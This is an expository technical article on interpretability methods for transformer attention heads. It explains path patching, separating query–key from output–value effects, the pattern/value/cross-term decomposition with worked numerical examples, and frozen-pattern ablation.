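# Separating query–key from output–value contributions with path patching

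## Attention heads and path patching

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that carry information from one place in a text to another. Each head computes where to read in the earlier text and what to pass on from there. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts, often want to know which of these two computations a behavior depends on. To find out, they run the model on two slightly different texts and copy selected internal values from one run into the other. Path patching is a narrow form of this experiment that changes what one component sends to one chosen receiver and leaves the other routes through the model as they were.

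### Inside an attention head

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the last token into a logit, or score, for every possible next token.

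*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, and a layer can influence a later one only by writing to it. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can subtract one head's output and add something else in its place. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so a head in the last layer reads a sum of well over a hundred terms.

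Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

For each token $j$ up to and including $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides it by the square root of $d_h$, the dimension of these vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

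$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern at token $i$. They are positive and sum to one, so a head that gives more attention to one token must give less to the others. Finally the head mixes the values in these proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream:

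$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives an attention score of $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ and a head output of $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The query and key matrices enter only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$, which determines the attention pattern, and the output and value matrices enter only through $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes for each token it reads. Elhage and colleagues call these the query–key (QK) circuit and the output–value (OV) circuit. With the attention pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, so all of the head's nonlinearity comes from the QK side.

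The split between the QK and OV circuits affects a model's predictions. In a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but the output of its OV circuit then depends only on "keep".

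The matrices are separate, but the same vector $x_j$ goes through both $W_K$ and $W_V$, and through $W_Q$ as well at the head's own position. If an earlier head adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at token $j$, the later head's key there shifts by $W_K\delta$ and its value by $W_V\delta$. Either shift may be close to zero, since each matrix reads only a small subspace of the residual stream (a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, the stream in hundreds or thousands), but this is not guaranteed. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition between heads, according to whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, key or value. Composition through queries or keys changes the attention pattern. Composition through values changes what the later head moves, and makes the pair act like one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product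 of the two heads' patterns.

### Activation patching

The formulas give the routes by which one head could affect another. Finding which routes a model uses for a given behavior requires experiments, and the basic method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and saves its internal activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the base run), replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value from the source run. The rest of the model computes as usual. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the patched activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for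 every component shows where that information is.

The choice of prompts determines what the map shows. Both prompts here are in English and are completed by a location, so components that handle language or grammar behave alike in the two runs, and patching them has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that handle the prompt's language, and that a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would locate those that select which fact to recall.

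The usual measure of effect is the logit difference, the model's score for one answer minus its score for a competing answer, here Rome minus Paris. It suits the architecture because every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and each addition changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities change less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. A component that raises both answers' scores equally has no effect on the logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it also detects components that make the correct answer less likely.

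The logit difference can mislead, however. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda considers a symmetric pair of prompts whose logit differences are $-x$ and $x$. An intervention that breaks the model and makes all logits equal has a logit difference of zero, halfway between the two, so it appears to have restored half of the behavior. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. Denoising puts a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt to test whether the behavior needs the original activation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models that score language models' answers, uses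 noising by default. It reserves zero ablation (replacing an activation with zeros) for cases where no contrasting prompt exists, because zeros can push the network into states it never enters in ordinary use.

Restoring a component and removing it can give sharply different results. If a component C responds only when A and B are both present, restoring A alone achieves nothing, while removing either one breaks the behavior. If A or B is enough, restoring either works and removing one has no effect. The AND case can arise in attention because a score is the product of a query and a key. Nanda describes some attention patterns as close to a logical AND between a query-side feature and a key-side feature. Patching a correct query into a run with unrelated keys may therefore do nothing. The OR case arises with backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite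 a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, enough to make an important head look minor under noising.

Depth also makes patching harder to interpret, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of everything upstream of it. Restoring a late neuron can therefore restore a behavior completely without revealing the earlier head that feeds it.

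### Path patching as an algorithm

An ordinary patch on a head's output changes the residual stream for every later component. If the model's answer changes, the head may have affected it directly or through one or more later heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate these routes while tracing how GPT-2 small predicts the right name to finish a sentence. The experimenter chooses a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is the place in the model where the sender's changed output should arrive. The method takes four runs of the model.

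1. Run the source prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run the base prompt and record the same.
3. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output set to its source-run value and every other head's output held at its base-run value. Save what the receiver would get under these conditions, but let nothing that follows from it spread through other heads.
4. Run the base prompt a last time. Change only the receiver, setting it to the saved value, and let everything after it compute normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched base run.

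The third run isolates the path by keeping every head between sender and receiver at its base-run output, so none of them can relay the change. The fourth run lets the change take effect, and the outputs of later heads can change in response. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts for each path.

A compact version appears in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). With $p$ for the clean prompt and $\tilde p$ for the corrupted one, the value to patch into the receiver is

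$$\tilde a_{\text{rec}} = a_{\text{rec}}\big(p \mid a_{\text{emit}} = a_{\text{emit}}(\tilde p)\big)$$

that is, the receiver's activation on the clean prompt given the sender's activation from the corrupted one. The formula does not mention the heads in between; the freezing in Wang and colleagues' third run is what keeps them out.

Unlike heads, the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute in the third run of Wang and colleagues' algorithm, so a "direct" path from one head to another includes any detour through an MLP. Nanda describes a stricter variant, direct path patching, which subtracts the sender's old output from the receiver's input, adds the new one, and leaves every other contribution unchanged. The two variants give the same result when the sender's output does not affect the MLPs in between. The choice matters in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues could remove almost any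 single MLP without much harm to the task, but removing all of them after the first layer destroyed performance.

Layer normalization raises a similar issue. Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the vector to a standard size, so changing one term in the sum slightly rescales all the others. Wang and colleagues recompute the normalization along with the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, apart from a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighboring weights. Nanda treats the scaling factor as a constant in his fast approximation to path patching. The resulting error should be small for a single head's output, because a small change at right angles to the rest of the stream hardly alters its length, and most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other.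 The error grows when the patch replaces a large part of the stream.

### The receiver can be a single input

For separating the two sides of a head, the most useful feature of the algorithm is the choice of receiver. In Wang and colleagues' definition it may be the final residual stream, which gives the sender's direct effect on the logits. It may also be the query, the key or the value input of a later head, taken alone. If no MLP intervenes and normalization is set aside, patching the path from a sender to a later head's query at token $i$ amounts to

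$$q_i^{\text{patched}} = q_i^{\text{base}} + W_Q\,(h_i^{\text{source}} - h_i^{\text{base}})$$

where $h_i$ is the sender's output at that token. The later head's keys and values stay as they were in the base run, so at that head the sender can act only by moving the attention pattern. Patching the value input does the reverse. The pattern stays put and the content changes.

Researchers working on larger models still use this division. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how language models track which item belongs to what as a text changes the pairings. It runs two forms of path patching, Q-patching to find senders that shape a receiver's query and V-patching to find senders that supply its values. The search selected 38 of the model's 672 heads, which alone reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random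 sets of heads of the same size. By contrast, the deductive-reasoning study patches the receiving head's activation as a whole. Its scores rank pairs of heads by how strongly one affects the other, but do not show whether the effect went through the receiver's query–key or output–value side.

Many newer models complicate single-input patches because they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. *Weight Patching* (2026), which transplants weights between models in place of activations, finds no clean way to replace one head's key or value weights, since the replacement would alter the whole group. Activation patching can avoid this problem. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, four query heads share each set of keys. To patch the keys for one head, the experimenters recompute only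 that head's attention scores, combining its base-run query with the source run's keys. The other three heads keep the original keys.

### A formal statement

Wang and colleagues defined path patching for one sender and a set of receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through any network. Their running example has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

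$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving every occurrence its own label produces a function of four inputs:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four inputs are equal, the network with copies is equivalent to the original. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the experimenter sets $x_3$ to the source prompt and the other three inputs to the base prompt. Inside an attention head, the query, key and value inputs can likewise each get their own copy of the upstream computation, so the experimenter can change one copy without changing the others.

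A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that matter. The test feeds the source prompt to every path not on the list and measures how much the output changes. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should not change. This reverses Wang and colleagues' procedure, which disturbs the path being tested and checks for a large change. The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of the average change to the change from replacing the whole input. The patched output corresponds to what the causal-inference researcher Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

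Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Their model had two attention layers and no MLPs, and they treated the normalization before a head as part of that head. They separately tested the textbook account's claims about the head's value, query and key inputs, on a scale where zero means no better than ignoring the induction heads. The claim that the value depends only on the token being copied explained 64.1% of the effect. The claim that the query depends only on the current token explained 48.7%, and the claim that the key depends only on a head that attends to the previous token explained 53.3%. Together, the three claims explained 28.2%. Adding more paths, including some that let the heads match several recent tokens instead of one, raised this to 73.5%.

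These figures measure sufficiency on one set of texts. If a majority vote among ten components determines the output, a hypothesis that lists only six of them can score perfectly while missing the other four. The same limit applies to later work that uses the method. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), for example, uses path patching to identify four groups of heads that together account for much, though not all, of a model's ability to report what is in a box.

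### Looking elsewhere or reading something different

A path into a head's query or key affects its attention pattern, while a path into its value affects the content it moves. This distinction separates the two effects for a single link between two heads, but not for the model's overall behavior, because the last run recomputes everything after the receiving head. A changed value changes that head's output, which may then enter a third head's query and change where it attends.

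The final answer is also not enough to tell whether the scores or the values changed. Suppose a head at the last token attends to two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Attending only to the first token would add 3 to the logit difference, and attending only to the second would subtract 3, so the head contributes about 2.3. An upstream change that swaps the two scores makes this contribution about −2.3, and so does one that swaps the two values and leaves the scores alone.

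Inside the head the two cases are distinct. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits the change in a head's output between two runs into a term for changed values and a term for changed weights. In the notation used above, with a prime for the altered run,

$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_j A'_{ij}\, \Delta v_j \;+\; W_O \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A large change in the values can still have little effect if the head gives those tokens little weight. The query–key and output–value contributions are much harder to separate in a whole model, where hundreds of heads feed into one another. An upstream change that alters the model's answer could have changed which tokens the later heads attend to, or what information they take from the same tokens.

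## Patching only the attention pattern or only the values

For a single head, an experimenter can tell these possibilities apart by replacing either the attention pattern or the values and leaving the other unchanged. Induction heads show that the two can vary almost independently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in a text of the form "A B … A", such a head attends from the second A to B because B followed A earlier, and then raises the probability of B. If the source prompt has C in place of B, the head attends to the same position, which now holds a different token, so the values change and the pattern hardly does. If the source prompt instead replaces the first A, the match that directed attention to B is gone, although B itself is the same.

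### How the patches work

A pattern-only patch gives a head the source run's attention pattern and leaves its values as in the base run. With a prime for the source run, the steps are:

1. Run the source prompt and record the head's attention weights $A'_{ij}$, taken after the softmax.
2. Run the base prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the base prompt again. At the chosen head, overwrite $A_{ij}$ with $A'_{ij}$, so that the head writes $W_O \sum_j A'_{ij} v_j$. Let everything after it compute as usual.
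4. Compare the logit differences of the two base-prompt runs.

A value-only patch overwrites the values $v_j$ with the source run's values $v'_j$, so the head writes $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v'_j$. Replacing both the pattern and the values reproduces the head's output from the source run, so this is the same as an ordinary patch of the whole head.

The source and base prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding tokens in the same positions, because a weight on the seventh token of the source prompt becomes a weight on the seventh token of the base prompt, whatever that token is. The experimenter also chooses where to replace the pattern. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) replaces complete rows of weights, but only at the last token of the prompt. A simple test of the code is to patch a run with its own patterns, which should change nothing. Gupta, Zhang and Jin did this in *Many Biases,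 One Circuit* (2026) and recovered the original logits to four decimal places.

Patching several layers at once complicates the definition. A patch in an early layer changes the residual stream from which heads in later layers compute their values, so those values differ from those in the base run unless the experimenter also holds them fixed.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, built a test in which patching only the attention pattern should give a different answer from patching the whole output. They trained small looped transformers, which send the text through the same layers several times, to follow arrows from node to node in a graph. In the source prompt, the current node is C, and an arrow leads from C to D. In the base prompt, the current node is A, and arrows lead from A to B and from C to E. Without any patch, the model answers D to the source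 prompt and B to the base prompt.

Giving the base run the source run's pattern should make the head look up C in the base prompt and find E, which is the answer to neither prompt. Patching the head's whole output should carry over D. With one head patched, the pattern-only patch produced E in 77.8% of cases, and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model tested on a similar task in words, the corresponding rates were 71.1% and 93.8% with sixteen heads patched. The frequent answer E is good evidence that the pattern-only patch transfers only the pattern, since the source prompt does not contain the arrow from C to E.

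### An exact identity

The effects of the pattern-only and value-only patches need not add up to the effect of replacing both. The reason is that a head multiplies weights by values. Write $\Delta A_{ij} = A'_{ij} - A_{ij}$ and $\Delta v_j = v'_j - v_j$. *PRISM-Δ* (2026), which presents a method for making a model give more weight to highlighted parts of a prompt, describes the weights as a routing channel and the values as a content channel, and writes the output with both changed as a product of sums. In the notation used here,

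$$h'_i = W_O \sum_j (A_{ij} + \Delta A_{ij})(v_j + \Delta v_j)$$

Multiplying this out and subtracting the base output $h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ leaves

$$\Delta h_i = \underbrace{W_O \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{W_O \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{cross term}}$$

A pattern-only patch changes the head's output by the pattern term, and a value-only patch changes it by the value term. The cross term appears only when both the pattern and the values change. The three terms add up exactly to the total change in the head's output, however large the changes are.

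Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives*, derive the same three terms for edits to a head's keys and values. They also express the cross term as the head's output with both factors changed, minus the output with only the pattern changed, minus the output with only the values changed, plus the unpatched output. An experimenter can therefore measure the cross term by running these four combinations.

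Huang and colleagues also give the shorter, two-term form, which multiplies the change in values by the new weights, $A'_{ij}$, instead of the old ones. This includes the cross term in the values' contribution. Multiplying the change in weights by the new values would include it in the pattern's contribution instead, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either.

Attention weights sum to one in both runs, so the changes $\Delta A_{ij}$ sum to zero. Adding the same vector to every token's value therefore has no effect on the pattern term, which depends on how much the values differ between the tokens that lose attention and the tokens that gain it. For the same reason, the cross term vanishes if all the values change by the same vector. It also vanishes if the weights and values change at different tokens. It can be large when a head attends more to a token whose value has also changed,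 which is to be expected when two prompts differ in a single word and later heads attend to that word.

The cross term also shrinks faster than the others. Halving the changes in both weights and values halves the pattern and value terms but quarters the cross term, so the cross term contributes little when the changes are small.

### Two worked examples

The logit-difference direction is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two competing answers. The dot product of $W_O v_j$ with this direction is the amount the head would add to the logit difference if it attended only to token $j$. This calculation treats the scale of the final normalization as constant and leaves out anything later heads and MLPs do with the head's output.

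Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose projected values are 2 and −2 in both runs. In the base run its attention weights are (0.9, 0.1), so it contributes $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.6$. In the source run the weights are (0.1, 0.9), so it contributes −1.6, a change of −3.2. Patching only the pattern produces this full change, while patching only the values has no effect because they are the same in both runs. The pattern therefore accounts for the whole effect under any choice of procedure.

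Now let both factors change. The weights go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.7) and the projected values from (1, −1) to (2, −3). The head's contribution in the four possible combinations is:

| | Base values (1, −1) | Source values (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Base pattern (0.8, 0.2)** | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Source pattern (0.3, 0.7)** | −0.4 | −1.5 |

The contribution falls from 0.6 to −1.5, a total change of −2.1. The pattern-only patch moves it from 0.6 to −0.4, so the pattern term is −1.0. The value-only patch moves it from 0.6 to 1.0, so the value term is +0.4. These add up to −0.6, and the remaining −1.5 is the cross term. The cross term can also be computed directly by multiplying each token's change in attention by its change in value and adding the results. The token that loses 0.5 of the attention rises in value by 1, which gives −0.5, and the token that gains 0.5 falls in value by 2, which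 gives −1.0.

Here the cross term is larger than either of the others, and the value-only patch shifts the contribution in the opposite direction to the total change. With the base weights, a rise of 1 at the heavily attended token outweighs a fall of 2 at the other, since $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. An experimenter who ran only this patch might conclude that the new content favors the base run's answer. But under the source pattern, the same change in content lowers the contribution from −0.4 to −1.5.

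### One head, three pattern shares

The pattern share is the fraction of an intervention's effect attributed to changed attention patterns. In the example where both factors change, this share depends on the direction of the patch.

Inserting the source pattern into the base run changes the contribution by −1.0 out of a total of −2.1, a pattern share of 48%. This is the fraction of the change that would occur if the head used the source run's attention pattern with the base run's values.

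Restoring the base pattern in the source run measures how much of the change would disappear if the head had the new contents but kept its old pattern. The contribution rises by 2.5, from −1.5 to 1.0. The difference between the two runs is only 2.1, so the pattern share is 119%. The share is above 100% because the restored contribution overshoots the base run's 0.6.

The values' share also depends on which run is patched. Inserting the source values into the base run gives −19%, and restoring the base values in the source run gives 52%. The shares for the pattern and the values add up to 100% only when they are measured in sequence, with the second change made on top of the first. Changing the pattern first gives 48% for the pattern and 52% for the values, while changing the values first gives 119% for the pattern and −19% for the values.

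Averaging over both orders gives the pattern 83% and the values 17%, which divides the cross term equally between them. The average is convenient for comparing many heads because it treats the two factors alike and their shares always sum to 100%, but it does not predict the result of any single patch. Inserting a pattern gives either 48% or 119%, depending on which prompt is the base.

All of this can happen within a single head. Interactions between different heads are another reason why the measured parts may not add up to the whole.

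### Cross terms in trained models

The example's numbers were chosen to make the cross term large, but its size varies a good deal among trained models. Huang and colleagues measured how much the term matters in two small Qwen2.5 language models. Over chosen spans of a prompt, they replaced a layer's stored keys, its values or both with those from a paired prompt. They then predicted how the model's preference between answers would change, either by adding only the separate effects of the new keys and the new values or by also including the cross term. Including it reduced the average error by at least 89% in each of six settings. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a retrieval task at layer 21, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.008.

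The advantage also depended on the size of the edit, as the algebra suggests. At a tenth of full strength, a simpler formula that kept only the leading part of the cross term did nearly as well as the exact one, with an error of about 0.00024 compared with about 0.00017. At full strength, the simpler formula's error was eleven times as large. Patches between different prompts usually replace activations completely, so they are more like the full-strength case.

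Wu and colleagues patched attention patterns in both directions, which allows the two effects to be compared directly. They trained a linear map that adjusts the graph models' residual stream before one more pass through the layers, so that the model advances exactly one node. The map raised accuracy on this task from 39.2% to 99.7%. Inserting the attention patterns from the run with the map into the run without it raised accuracy to 61.6%, recovering 37% of the 60.5-point gain. Restoring the original patterns in the run with the map lowered accuracy to 68.1%, removing 52% of the gain.

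Ouro's result on its language task was much simpler. The steered patterns alone produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for full steering. The unsteered model scored zero, as did the steered model with unsteered patterns and the run that patched only the values. The pattern share is therefore close to 100% in both directions. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though. An answer counts as correct if its logit is the highest, so a moderate cross term could change the logits without changing the score.

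Gupta and colleagues patched between two versions of the same model on one prompt, instead of between two prompts in one model. They wanted to know why the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning, makes language models easier to mislead with remarks like "I think the answer is B". They measured how much such a remark raises the probability of the wrong option. In six middle layers, they swapped the attention patterns of the models from before and after this stage, testing each direction separately. The swap closed 73% of the gap between the two models in one direction and 72% in the other for Tulu-3-8B, and 62% and 61% for OLMo-2-7B.

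The order made almost no difference there. This is consistent with small changes having small cross terms, since the two versions are closely related and respond only slightly differently to the cue. But the shares sum to more than 100% in Tulu, where exchanging the values while keeping each model's own patterns moved the measure by another 33% to 38%. Gupta and colleagues note that each exchange tests whether one kind of change is sufficient on its own, and the results need not sum to 100%. The remaining layers and the MLPs also keep their own weights, so the models differ in more than their patterns and values.

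The same warning applies to an experiment on a single head. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026) gave the small model Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, replacing the output of one head recovered 0.97 of the effect. Patching only this head's pattern scored 0.35 and patching only its values scored 0.88, which sum to 1.23. Li and colleagues state that these numbers are not an additive decomposition. Their score also penalizes overshooting, so a patch that moved the output 112% of the way would get the same 0.88 as one that moved it 88% of the way. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the content this head picks up at the last token matters more than the change in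 where it attends.

### Patterns, scores, queries and keys

An experimenter can also intervene before the attention pattern is computed, either on the scores that enter the softmax or on the query and key vectors that produce those scores.

Replacing a full row of scores has the same effect as replacing that row of the pattern, because the softmax turns identical rows of scores into identical rows of weights. The results differ when the experimenter replaces only one token's entry, as Nanda proposes for finding out which connections matter. In the example with changing weights, replacing the base weight of 0.8 with the source weight of 0.3 leaves weights of 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the head writes a smaller mixture than it ever would without the patch. This can disturb a model that relies on the head's average output as a constant. Nanda mentions rescaling the weights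 afterwards as a possible remedy.

Replacing a single score avoids this problem because the softmax still makes the weights sum to one. However, adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the pattern, so the source run's scores may have a different baseline from the base run's. For example, the base run could have scores of 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the source run scores of 0 and 0.85, which give weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Patching the first score then makes both weights 0.5. If the source scores were instead 5 and 5.85, the source pattern would be the same, but patching the first score would raise that token's weight to 0.99, even though the source run gives it less attention than the base run does. Nanda thinks such large offsets are unlikely with well-chosen pairs of prompts.

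Patching only the query combines the source run's query with the base run's keys, and the resulting pattern may resemble neither run's. Getting the source pattern requires replacing the query and every key it is compared with. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that this gives exactly the same result as swapping the patterns directly. In Tulu, patching only the queries moved the measure by 46% to 50%, and patching only the keys moved it by 35% to 45%. These effects sum to more than the 72% to 73% from patching the complete pattern.

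Part of the reason is that the attention score is itself a product of the query and key. If a one-dimensional query and key both go from 1 to 2, the score goes from 1 to 4, but changing only one of them raises it to 2. The score therefore has its own cross term, which equals 1 here. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* splits the change in a score into a key term and a query term, and includes this interaction in the key term. The softmax adds another nonlinearity.

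Within a single run, the product form allows a finer breakdown. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines why a head in GPT-2 small attends to one name in a sentence more than to another. It writes the difference between the two attention scores as a sum, with one term for each pairing of a query-side component with a key-side component. The largest contributions came from two heads in the previous layer on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side. This breakdown explains the head's scores, but measuring how the resulting pattern affects the model's answer requires a pattern-only patch.

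### Blocking attention to a token

Attention knockout is a common experiment that looks similar but tests something different. The experimenter picks a token and prevents a head from attending to it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), for example, sets the scores for chosen pairs of tokens to minus infinity in every head of a range of layers. The softmax then gives those connections a weight of zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.

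Huang and colleagues give a formula for the result. Let $y$ be the head's weighted mixture of values, let $\alpha_G$ be the total weight on the deleted tokens, and let $w_G$ be their part of the mixture, which is the sum of their values times their weights. Deleting them changes the mixture by

$$\Delta y = \frac{\alpha_G\, y - w_G}{1 - \alpha_G}$$

The head in the earlier example has weights (0.8, 0.2) and values (1, −1), so it contributes 0.6. Blocking the first token changes this contribution by $(0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.8)/0.2 = -1.6$, to −1.0. Patching in the source pattern lowered it only to −0.4, because the source run still gives the first token a weight of 0.3. If both runs had the same pattern, a pattern-only patch would do nothing, while blocking would still lower the contribution by 1.6.

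Knockout shows whether a model depends on a connection, while a pattern-only patch shows whether a difference between two runs depends on a change in the connection's strength. Knockout also removes everything that passes through the connection. Gupta and colleagues tried a milder version on Gemma-2-2b. They reduced attention to a misleading cue to a tenth of its normal strength, which removed 75% of the wrong answers that the cue had added. But when the cue pointed to the correct option, the same reduction removed 76% of the cue's benefit.

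### Replacing a pattern with an idealized one

A researcher can also write the substitute pattern by hand, rather than take it from another run, to test whether a simple rule describes what a head attends to. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reported such a test in a replication note that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper.

Scherlis studied transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, which usually develop a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting increase in loss, the model's average prediction error, with the increase from ablating the whole head. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference, meaning that it increased the loss by about 1% as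 much as ablation did.

The induction head was harder to imitate. Scherlis first used a rule that the head attends to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches of the last two tokens, so that "A B C … A B" makes the head attend to C, recovered a further 10%. The remaining quarter must come from parts of the head's attention that neither rule captures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues needed similar longer matches in their account of induction heads.

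These percentages are not pattern shares. For example, if the previous-token head's pattern is nearly the same for every text, a pattern-only patch between two texts of equal length will change almost nothing, and whatever the head contributes to the difference between them must pass through its values. A recovery of 99% is then compatible with a pattern share close to zero. But the induction head's pattern depends on which tokens recur in the text, so patching it from one text to another could have a large effect.

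*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a constructed attention pattern as a baseline. It studies heads that copy names from earlier in the text, in sentences where one name occurs twice. Such a head may copy the repeated name less strongly just because it divides a fixed amount of attention between the two occurrences. To test whether the model does more than that, the paper keeps the head's total attention to the two occurrences but splits it equally between them, leaving the values unchanged. It then compares the effect with that of the head's own pattern.

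## Ablation with frozen and with recomputed patterns

Ablating a head can also help separate query–key from output–value contributions. Removing the head's output changes the queries and keys of later heads, so those heads may attend to different tokens. An experimenter can either recompute the later attention patterns after the ablation or freeze them at their original values. The difference between the two results estimates how much of the head's influence comes from changing later attention patterns. The comparison needs no source prompt, so it works on ordinary text.

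### The model as a sum of paths

The argument for freezing attention patterns comes from the algebra that Elhage and colleagues worked out for transformers without MLPs. A first run of such a model records every attention pattern, and a second run uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The second run multiplies activations only by fixed weights and the recorded patterns, so apart from normalization its logits are a linear function of the token embeddings.

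A model with two layers and one head in each is enough to show this. Call the first head P and the second I, write $M_P$ and $M_I$ for their products $W_O W_V$, and let $x_i$ now stand for the embedding of token $i$. Head I reads the embeddings plus whatever P added to them. Multiplying out gives the final residual stream as four terms:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = \underbrace{x_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A^P_{ij} M_P x_j}_{\text{P alone}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A^I_{ij} M_I x_j}_{\text{I alone}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \Big(\sum_j A^I_{ij} A^P_{jk}\Big) M_I M_P x_k}_{\text{P, then I}}$$

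Each term is a path from the input to the output, and the last term is the virtual head that heads P and I form. At every layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips them all, so a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(1+H)^L$ paths. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 169 paths and a six-layer model has about 4.8 million.

The weights $A^I_{ij}$ are constants in this sum, but the model's full nonlinear computation produced them. If P affected where I attends, that effect is contained in $A^I$, and none of the four terms attributes it to P.

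### Removing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns to test whether virtual heads matter in a two-layer model. A comparison of weight matrices had suggested that they do not, but many virtual heads with negligible effects could still add up to something. An ordinary ablation can't settle this, because no single activation holds a virtual head's output. Their algorithm removes all paths above a given length instead:

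1. Run the model and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the patterns forced to their saved values. Compute and save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Compute and save each head's output as before, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition admits paths that go through one more head.

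In the second run, only the direct path reaches the logits, so the model predicts each token from the one before it. The third run adds the paths through single heads, and the fourth adds the paths through pairs of heads. A two-layer model has no paths through more than two heads, so its fourth run should reproduce the loss of the untouched model, which provides a check on the code. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal contribution of the newly added paths.

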